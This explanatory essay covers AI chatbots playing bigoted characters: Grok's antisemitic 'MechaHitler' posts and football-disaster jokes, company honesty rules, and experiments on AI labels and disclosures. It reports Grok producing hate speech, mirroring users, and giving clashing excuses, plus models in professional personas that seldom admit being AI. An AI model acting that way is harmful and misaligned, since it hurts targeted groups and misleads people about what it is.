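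Grok later said that it had used the name MechaHitler, a character in a video game, as "pure satire". But a statement is performative only if both sides know at the time that it isn't sincere, so claiming satire afterwards doesn't make it performative. Grok also called one post "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration", according to Associated Press' *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler* (2025). The first explanation implies that Grok acted deliberately and the second implies that it didn't, and both came from the chatbot whose reliability was in question.

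xAI's explanation deserves more weight because it came from tests. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had experimented with Grok's instructions to find the lines responsible. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply "just like a human". When a thread contained hate speech, Grok matched it. (NPR pointed instead to an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which xAI removed that Tuesday. Both could have contributed.)

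If xAI is right, Grok began imitating the people around it without being asked, much as some models become more theatrical when users are emotional. Inside the model, this might look a lot like role-play, but Grok's audience had no reason to think it was playing a character.

Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which shifted some of the blame to users. xAI's apology blamed "deprecated code", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The text reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) adds that the code was active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model". That independence might reassure other businesses that use the model, but the public had little reason to care which part of xAI's system had failed. xAI trained the model, wrote its instructions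 and owned the network that published the posts, so only xAI and the users could be blamed. Poland's digital minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission. A Turkish court restricted Grok, though over vulgar remarks about President Erdoğan and other public figures.

Grok's posts of March 2026 fall between role-play and speech in its own voice. Football fans asked Grok to be vulgar about rival clubs, and it produced jokes about the 1958 Munich air disaster, the fatal crush at Hillsborough in 1989 and the death of the Liverpool forward Diogo Jota. Sky Sports reports that one account with Celtic branding told it "don't hold back". Grok was not playing a character, but the posts were closer to performative speech than the praise of Hitler was, because the fans knew they were getting insults they had asked for.

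Although the users' requests were visible, Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X about the posts, and the British government called them sickening. *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts'* (Vurley, 2026) reported that X had opened an investigation. X also took posts down. The complaint did not depend on anyone thinking that Grok or xAI despised the dead, since bereaved relatives have just as much reason to be hurt by a joke when a rival fan requested it.

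### What a screenshot leaves out

A screenshot of the landlord's last reply leaves out the novelist's request and any warning the app showed at the start. Even a screenshot of the whole conversation would leave out an operator's instructions, because they were never on the screen.

The position of a cue therefore matters as much as its wording. The warning in Historical Figures Chat came at the start of each conversation, so a screenshot of a later answer would not include it. Liv had an "AI managed by Meta" label on her profile and, according to RNZ (2025), a small watermark on each of her pictures. Anyone who copied a picture also copied its watermark, but her words had no similar marker.

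The audience for extracts can be much larger than the audience for the conversations. By the time users had downloaded Historical Figures Chat about 9,000 times, tweets that mentioned it had passed 6 million views, according to figures from NBC News in Israel National News. That is roughly

$$\frac{6{,}000{,}000}{9{,}000} \approx 670$$

views for each download. Views are not people, and some of those tweets had no screenshot. The app later reached tens of thousands of downloads. Even so, far more people probably met the app's Nazis on Twitter than in the app, where the warning was.

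Deleting an AI's post limits how many new people see it, but can also make the post easier to mistake for the AI's own view, because anyone who sees a copy can no longer open the thread to find out what the user asked. After X removed Grok's posts in July 2025, the Associated Press had to rely on screenshots for some of them.

Showing the request alongside the reply doesn't guarantee that people will interpret the reply correctly either. Attiah posted screenshots of her conversation with Liv, and Ma's article reports her questions next to the answers. Readers could see that she had asked leading questions, but the coverage still presented the replies as admissions. Seeing the request helps only people who know how strongly a question can shape a language model's output.

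### Why these incidents say little about frequency or influence

Journalists report the cases in which a user misunderstands a character, and nobody knows how many ordinary conversations there were for each one. Graphika's *Character Flaws* gives some sense of scale, though it counts characters, not misunderstandings. Graphika searched five character platforms for bots active at the end of January 2025. None had more than 50 hateful or violent extremist characters, out of tens or hundreds of thousands. On a platform with 50,000 characters, that would be at most one in a thousand.

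This figure could understate or overstate the problem. The researchers' search terms would miss a bigoted character with an innocent name and description, such as the landlord, and a single character can have tens of thousands of conversations. But many people who open a chat with a notorious killer presumably know what they are looking at.

Outrage is also a poor measure of how often people mistake a character's views for the AI's. The ADL understood that Historical Figures Chat only imitated Hitler, and the football clubs could object to Grok's jokes without believing that Grok meant them. Counting complaints would group these critics with people like the novelist's friend, who takes the landlord's opinion for the AI's.

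None of these reports measured anyone's views before and after the incidents. Andrew Torba, who founded a social network popular with extremists, greeted Grok's antisemitic posts with "Incredible things are happening", but he was already receptive to such views. The incidents do show that a company can face serious consequences for words a user requested, however the audience interpreted them.

### What Anthropic's honesty exemption covers

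Companies that train models must decide in advance which characters the models may play. In the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and colleagues exempt performative assertions from Claude's honesty norms. So when Claude plays the landlord for the novelist, it is not lying to her, even if what the landlord says about unpaid rent is false.

Suppose an operator puts the same landlord in a companion app without saying he is a character, and a lonely user takes the landlord's opinions for the AI's own. Only one side knows this is a performance, so the definition no longer fits. It isn't a clear case of lying either, because Claude never presented the opinions as its own. Claude may be unable to tell that the user has misunderstood, since it has only his messages to go on. But if the user asks whether he can legally turn such a family away from his own spare flat, that strongly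 suggests he has stopped treating the landlord as fiction, and Claude would have good reason to answer as itself.

The friend with the screenshot took no part in the conversation, and Claude doesn't know he exists. The exemption correctly classes Claude as honest with the novelist, but it cannot prevent the friend from mistaking the character's views for Claude's. Claude could reduce that risk by ending every speech with a disclaimer, but that would spoil the novelist's scene to protect a reader who may never appear.

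Askell and colleagues report that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. In their example, a rule to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions might teach Claude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule that Claude must disown every unpleasant character could plausibly teach the same lesson, though nobody appears to have tested this.

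The constitution handles harm, including harm to people like the tenants, separately from honesty. The tenants are neither users nor operators, so Claude doesn't take instructions from them, but Askell and colleagues want it to give weight to the interests of third parties. Suppose the novelist asks Claude, as the landlord, to write a leaflet against a real family on her street. She and Claude both know that the leaflet isn't Claude's opinion, so there is no dishonesty, but it could still hurt the family. Claude would have to refuse because of that harm, even though it would be writing in character.

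### OpenAI's order of authority and a platform's ban

OpenAI approaches the problem by asking whose instructions count. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user or operator can override, from defaults, which apply until somebody asks for something else. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions aimed at catastrophic risks, physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order of authority. Insults come under a default, so the model should generally "roast" a user who asks for it, despite the policy against abuse.

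For the novelist, this probably leads to the same result as Anthropic's exemption, because she asked for the landlord and knows what he is. The results could differ when an operator writes the character. Anthropic's definition requires the user to know the words are a performance. Under OpenAI's scheme, an operator's explicit instruction seems to be enough to change the model's point of view, whether or not the user can see it. OpenAI promises never to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity through hidden instructions in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that promise does not cover another company's companion app.

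The roast is also a poor guide to hateful speech, because the person who asks for the insult is its target. Neither the landlord's tenants nor the families of those who died at Hillsborough asked for anything. A request can show only the user's own consent, not that of the people the character attacks. The hard rules cover the worst cases. A character who recruits for a terrorist group could contribute to physical harm, while a courteous speech in a novel about 1962 is very unlikely to.

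Publishing rules like these helps people who see only an extract of a conversation. OpenAI argues that a public document helps people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a bug. Someone shown a screenshot could look up whether the company intends its model to play bigots on request, and learn that playing one implies no agreement. Few angry readers will do this, but a journalist writing about the screenshot might. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document, so it is a better guide to the company's intentions than to how any given model will behave.

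Character.AI had a simpler rule. After Hall's experiment, the company said that hate speech and extremism violated its terms of service, Firstpost reported. A ban like this applies regardless of who asked for the content or what anyone knew, so moderators don't have to guess what a user had in mind. But read literally, it could remove the novelist's landlord character along with the Islamic State recruiter, and it did not keep extremist characters off the site. Futurism reported in March 2026 that CNN had found several characters there modelled on school shooters, including one that used a real killer's photograph.

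### Whether to allow such characters

One argument for allowing bigoted characters is that people lose something useful when a model refuses to play them faithfully. A novelist who needs a bigoted landlord would get one who apologises for his views, and students would get a Henry Ford without his antisemitism. Askell and colleagues argue that an unhelpful answer is never automatically a safe one. This matters particularly for history, because a cleaned-up portrayal of a bigot misinforms people about how prejudice sounded and how reasonable it seemed to those who held it.

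Teachers also have long experience with the method. In Education Week (2023), the professor Michael Littman points out that visitors to Colonial Williamsburg, a living-history museum in Virginia, have always interviewed people in character. The same article describes a chatbot imitating Barack Obama that called the introduction of the Common Core school standards "botched", an opinion the real Obama had not expressed. Chatbots evidently invent opinions for respectable characters too, so teachers would still have to check the answers against real sources even if bigoted characters were banned.

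The strongest reason for limits is that some people build bigoted characters to spread bigotry. The Algemeiner's *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (2025) reports that the Middle East Media Research Institute, which monitors extremist material, found custom AIs with names like "Fuhrer AI" that neo-Nazis had set up to promote Hitler's ideology. Their creators want users to take the characters' views seriously. Labeling such a character as humor does not make it harmless. Index on Censorship (2025) reports that chatbots presented as "fun" or "satirical" have been willing to promote terrorism. It also gives the example of a teenage boy who asks his AI girlfriend what she thinks of Andrew Tate, an influencer known for misogyny. The boy cares about her answer and is not asking her to act out a scene.

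Defenders of such characters can compare them to those in video games. Gizmodo's *Character.ai Lets Users Role Play With Chatbots Based on School Shooters* anticipates the argument that there is no strong evidence that violent games or films make people violent. The comparison works reasonably well for a villain who threatens the player, but less well for one who argues with the player, because chatbots assigned a position have changed people's opinions in experiments. Those experiments don't show that a school shooter who calls himself your best friend is persuasive, but they are a reason to treat a character who argues for something differently from one who only behaves badly.

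A rule based on the opinion a character voices would treat the novelist the same as the people behind "Fuhrer AI". Purpose distinguishes them much better, but a model usually has to rely on what someone says their purpose is, and the creator of the school shooter characters said they were educational. Operators can check more than the model can, including what else a person has built, who uses it and for how long, and whether a character presented as a history lesson ever mentions the victims.

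## Tests of labels and other framing

Operators who allow bigoted characters can label the landlord as AI-generated or as fiction, reveal the instructions behind him, have a tenant answer him, or let the AI comment on him in its own voice. Researchers have tested versions of several of these cues on policy arguments, satire and chatbots posing as professionals. None of those experiments used a fictional bigot voiced by an AI, so applying their results to the landlord requires some inference. Some measured whether people recognised what a speaker was doing, while others measured whether people believed a false claim or how far their attitudes shifted.

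### Labels that say "AI"

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest cue, an authorship label, on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

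Support rose by 9.74 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label made a difference of 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so any real effect was probably small. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Yet 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed that an AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label.

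Gallegos and colleagues chose topics on which few people have firm opinions, and used messages full of evidence and expert endorsements. They suggest that such arguments may persuade people regardless of who makes them, and that an AI label might weaken a personal, human-sounding appeal more. A label might therefore weaken the landlord's stories about former tenants more than his argument about property. This fits how the Japanese students treated an AI's testimony.

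An AI label does little to prevent misreading, though. The novelist's friend already knows that a chatbot wrote the landlord's speech, but he wrongly thinks the chatbot meant it. An "AI-generated" label identifies the AI as the source without mentioning the character, so it might even confirm his suspicion.

### Revealing the instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared an AI label with an *intent disclosure*, which tells people both that they are dealing with an AI and what it has been instructed to do. In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults exchange two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot about one of 60 policies. They instructed the chatbot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Only the disclosure varied, and the chatbot had no information about which one each person had seen.

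| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A card before the chat, and a banner during it, saying that they were talking to an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same card with the chatbot's position and instructions added, and a banner saying "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" | 6.3 points |

The AI label was hard to miss. Participants had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and 97.8% of those who saw the label alone remembered it afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, including the one without a label, 98–99% knew this. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group also wrongly remembered seeing a label.

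This explanation is plausible for a chat window, but it doesn't fit the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, where many people learned something new from the label and it still made no difference. Perhaps people don't think a good argument is worse because it comes from a machine.

People who saw the instructions as well as the AI label, on the other hand, reported looking harder for flaws in the chatbot's arguments and found the conversation more manipulative than those who saw only the label did. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label, so they hadn't lost interest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the disclosure caused these effects, because the card revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to conceal the aim all at once.

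*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found a similar reaction to a different warning. In the study, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception that each of them held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the stronger of two partisan warnings, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The weaker one reduced the chatbot's influence by 23%, and both reduced it significantly more than a vague note about AI bias that mentioned no party. In the transcripts, people who had read the stronger partisan warning argued back more.

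But in that experiment, the chatbot was presenting the consensus view among economists. The warning made people resist a correction they might have been better off accepting, and also reduced their general trust in AI chatbots. Similarly, a warning that the landlord is a bigot may lead readers to dismiss his accurate remark about the law in 1962 along with his false one about unpaid rent.

Telling people about an AI's bias has failed to protect them from it in some experiments. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, with 2,582 people, in which an AI suggested slanted sentence completions as people wrote about social issues. Their attitudes moved towards its slant. Explaining the bias before or after the exercise did not reduce the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Sterling Williams-Ceci,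 the lead author, said this surprised the researchers because such warnings have worked against misinformation.

The two situations may differ because people can argue with a chatbot, whereas a writing assistant's words become part of their own essay. If so, an intent disclosure might help a player who argues with the landlord in someone else's game more than it helps the novelist who is writing the landlord's scene with the AI.

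For the landlord, an operator could write something like "We told this AI to play a landlord who refuses tenants because of their religion, and to defend his reasons." This might reduce his influence by less than half, because it does not reveal a campaign to change anyone's mind. Both this label and a disclosure of intent might make the landlord less persuasive without stopping the friend from thinking that the AI agrees with him. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured people's own opinions but did not ask what they thought the chatbot believed, and people credited Pepper with a position they knew somebody had assigned.

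Companies also have reasons to dislike intent disclosures. People who saw the instructions rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. In a detective game, showing players the landlord's instructions might reveal the murderer. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect may fade as people get used to the disclosures, and that an operator could write a misleading one. They suggest making the disclosures binding and open to audit.

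### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to ensure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless that is obvious. The text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page does not require them to disclose what they have told the AI to do. Disclosing those instructions halved persuasion in a chat, whereas disclosing that the chatbot was an AI had no measurable effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would also require providers to disclose their intent, and cite as a model the EU's rules on political advertising, which make advertisers name their sponsors.

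Besides limiting persuasion, Article 50 has purposes such as preventing fraud and impersonation, which an AI label may serve well. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) discuss products in which a landlord might appear. A computer-controlled character in a single-player game needs no label if every player will realise that nobody else is there. For companion apps, one notice at the start is probably not enough, because users may become attached to the AI. The guidelines also caution against showing warnings so often that people stop noticing them ("banner blindness"). But all this advice concerns whether users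 know they are talking to a machine, and a player who knows that can still think the game endorses the landlord's views.

Article 50's special rule for satire and fiction covers deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-generated images, audio or video. If a deepfake is part of an evidently satirical or fictional work, its makers may disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission judges whether fiction is evident by its style (irony or exaggeration, for example), where it appears and what the audience expects. Ambiguous works don't qualify. A realistic video of the courteous landlord might well be too ambiguous if his maker published it without the rest of the story. The ordinary label would then apply, and viewers would learn that the video was artificial but not that the man in it was a character.

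The chatbot rule doesn't protect the friend, because it covers people who interact with an AI directly and he received the landlord's speech from the novelist. The guidelines encourage platforms to preserve labels on AI content that others have made, but the AI Act does not make them responsible for doing so. Article 50 does require providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, but a person reading the landlord's speech won't see them.

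### Labels on satire

A label can also identify the kind of speech people are reading. In 2019, Kelly Garrett and Shannon Poulsen compared several warnings on false Facebook posts. A notice that the source described itself as humorous reduced belief in the posts and worked better than warnings from fact-checkers or other users. Garrett suspected that the notice worked because it explained why the post was false instead of only stating that it was.

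This is encouraging for labels that describe the speech itself, but the labels changed belief in a claim, and a novel is harder to label than a satirical headline. Readers who learn that a headline is satire can usually conclude that the event never happened, but novels mix invented people with real history. A "fiction" label on the landlord's speech covers both his claims about the law in 1962 and his claims about unpaid rent, so the reader still can't tell which are true. A warning about errors may not help either, since it didn't help the students who read short stories.

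*Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* reviews why people misunderstand satire. To understand it, people need to know about the events behind it and make the effort to work out why something seems wrong. Even those who make the effort may have a motive to misread it, because taking satire as an endorsement spares them from seeing their own side ridiculed. A label can supply missing knowledge and save some effort, but it doesn't remove the motive.

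Some readers see the joke but mistake its target, as Colbert's conservative viewers may have done. A label for them would have to name the target, as in "a satire on landlords who discriminate". This would ruin a deadpan joke, and many readers would find it condescending. The novelist also may not be writing satire.

Who writes the label may also matter. Garrett and Poulsen's most successful notice relied on the publisher's own description of itself, which readers have little reason to dispute. By analogy, a statement from the novelist or the game studio that the landlord is a villain should convince more people than a warning from a platform's moderators. But a label from a character's creator is only as trustworthy as the creator, and the people who built "Fuhrer AI" could call their character satire too.

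### Cues inside the story

Authors can also show what they think of a character within the story, for example by including an opponent, as *All in the Family* did with Mike. But every viewer of an episode saw both Mike and Archie, so the surveys can't show how much Mike helped. Researchers could test this better by giving some readers the landlord's speech alone and others the same speech with a tenant's reply, then asking both groups what they think the author believes.

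A reply might also make the landlord less persuasive. People argued back more after disclosures of intent and after warnings of bias, and a tenant who produces her rent receipts gives readers a counterargument they may not have thought of. But if her objection is weak and the landlord refutes it, readers may find his case more convincing than if nobody had objected.

The story can also show the landlord suffering for what he does. In 1965, the psychologist Albert Bandura published an experiment in which young children watched a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. Children who saw the adult punished copied the attack less than children who saw him rewarded. When the experimenters then offered the children treats for copying him, the difference disappeared. The punishment had made the children less willing to copy the attack, but they had still learned it. Similarly, a novel in which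 the landlord ends up with empty flats might make his conduct less attractive, but readers might still remember his claim about unpaid rent. The analogy is loose, because adults judging an opinion are very different from children copying an attack.

A narrator can contradict a character's claim directly. The unreliable narrator in the experiments on false facts made readers a little more careful, but she was also the source of the errors. Those experiments did not test a reliable narrator who contradicts the landlord, but she ought to do better because she gives readers the correct fact as well as a reason to doubt him.

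Exaggeration is the least suitable cue for this character. It can make an act easier to recognise, but it did not prevent misreadings of Colbert. Prejudiced readers can also easily decide that a landlord who shouts slurs is nothing like them, as some did with Mr Biggott, and the novelist didn't ask for a character like that.

### Remarks out of character

An AI can also step out of character, as Jon Stewart did, and comment on the landlord before the scene, during it or afterwards.

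A remark before the scene is much like an intent disclosure, so the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr is the closest evidence for it. Corrections that come afterwards have a harder job. *Enhancing misinformation correction* measured the opinions of 876 people before they encountered misinformation, after it, and again after a retraction. The misinformation had shifted 504 of them in its direction, and 364 still held the biased opinion after the retraction:

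$$\frac{364}{504} \approx 72\%$$

Some of these shifts may have been ordinary fluctuation between questionnaires. The misinformation was also news, which people have more reason to believe than a landlord in a novel. Still, the result makes it doubtful that a one-sentence remark after the landlord's speech would undo any influence it had. The sleeper effect and the cool reception of an actor who had just played a villain are further reasons to put the remark before the speech.

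Remarks during the scene might work better against factual errors, because students who had to flag each mistake in a story repeated fewer of them. But such remarks would also interrupt the scene the most, and an AI that keeps disowning the landlord treats the person who invented him as though she might have forgotten he is made up.

Interruptions could do more harm than that to some users. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague argue that constant reminders that a chatbot is not human could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. They also doubt that such reminders help users who knowingly sought out a chatbot. A remark about what the AI thinks of the landlord might be less painful than a reminder that it isn't human,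 but it would also break the illusion, so an operator should consider who is using the app before scheduling one every few minutes.

An AI that steps out of character only when someone asks would avoid most of these drawbacks, but operators can't assume a model will step out when asked. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested whether 16 models would acknowledge being an AI while playing a professional such as a neurosurgeon. As neurosurgeons, they did so only 22.7% of the time. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised this to 26.2%, while adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. The effect of the specific instruction varied widely by model, from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of almost 90.

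Describing the part to the models as role-play lowered the figure to 12.4%. So telling a model that the landlord is role-play may make it less likely to break character, even though telling a user the same thing should make her less likely to believe him.

*Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that models playing a character were less likely to disclose that they were AIs when the character's description was longer. A novelist who describes a landlord in detail might get a better character but find it harder to get a straight answer from the AI playing him.

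These experiments tested whether models would admit to being an AI, and a model might disown a bigoted opinion more readily. Until someone tests this, it is safer for an operator to include a specific instruction, such as "If the user asks what you think yourself, stop playing the landlord and answer," though this helps only users who think to ask.

### The landlord's scene with four cues

The following version of the landlord's scene has a notice at the top, a tenant who answers back, a narrator who reveals what is in the rent book, and a remark from the AI at the end.

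> *A novelist asked an AI to write this scene. The landlord is invented, and the AI is playing a part when it gives his reasons.*
>
> "It isn't personal," the landlord said. "Families of your faith fall behind on the rent. My other tenants would move out, and the law leaves the choice to me."
>
> The woman took a bundle of receipts from her handbag and put it on his desk. "Six years," she said. "Show me the month I was late."
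>
> He straightened the bundle without untying the string. "A man may decide who lives under his own roof," he said. The rent book lay open at his elbow. Two of his tenants owed him money that spring, and both of them belonged to his own church.
>
> *Out of character: I don't share his opinion of these families, and I invented his claim about their rent. In many places the law did leave the choice to him in 1962. Since 1968, the Fair Housing Act has barred most American landlords from refusing tenants because of their religion.*

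Each cue addresses a different misreading, or more than one:

| Cue | Misreading it addresses | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | That the AI or its maker agrees with him | Mixed. Revealing a chatbot's instructions halved its influence on opinions, but people who knew a robot's position was assigned still thought it believed what it said |
| Tenant's reply | That the story is on his side | Suggestive. Most viewers sided with Mike over Archie, but the surveys had no version without Mike |
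| Rent book | That families of that faith are bad at paying rent | Indirect. Readers took fewer errors from an unreliable narrator, but nobody in those stories corrected the errors |
| Closing remark | That the AI agrees with him, and that his claims about rent and the law are a guide to the present | Weak for a remark that comes last. Many people kept their biased opinions after a retraction |

The notice and the closing remark are the easiest cues to lose. If the friend receives a screenshot of only the middle paragraphs, he can't tell that an AI was playing a part, but he can still see the receipts and the rent book. A screenshot of the landlord's first speech would leave out all four cues. The novelist could guard against this by repeating the notice beside every speech, but that would make the scene almost unreadable.

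In a live chat, the AI usually voices only the landlord. It would have to add narration or a second character to include the receipts and the rent book, and a user playing the tenant may not want the AI to answer for her. She can produce the receipts herself, but a model that stays fully in character will invent another excuse.

The novelist can delete the notice and the closing remark before she publishes. The tenant and the rent book are harder to remove because they are part of the story, and they change it. She asked for a landlord whose reasons sounded plausible, but her readers now know that the evidence against him is on his desk.
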